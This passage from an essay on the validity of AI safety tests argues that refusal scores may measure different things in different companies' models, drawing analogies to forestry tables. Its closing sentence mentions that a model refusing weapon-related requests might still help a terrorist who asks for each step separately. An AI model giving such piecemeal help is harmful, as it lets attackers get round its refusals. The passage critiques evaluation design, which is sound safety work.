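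The test might also become valid in Borsboom's sense, but only if differences in the mechanism caused the differences in scores. The developer could check this by weakening the mechanism and seeing whether the model then failed on harmful requests absent from its training. If it failed only on requests that resembled the test, the training would have produced something more like the barnyard grass.

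Even a successful check would apply only to models with that mechanism. If another company trained its models differently, the dozen failures might be unconnected in those models. The same questions would then measure one attribute in the first company's models and several in the second's, so a regulator who compared the two scores would be comparing different things.

A category that training has made real may still be wrong for the rule. The foresters' tables became accurate for timber, but they left out the undergrowth, fallen wood and insects that had kept the soil fertile. The first generation of conifers grew well, and the damage became obvious only with the second, many decades later. Similarly, a model might have a single, well-tested mechanism for refusing requests that mention weapons. Its refusal score would measure something real, but the model might still help a terrorist who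 asked for each step separately and never mentioned a weapon.
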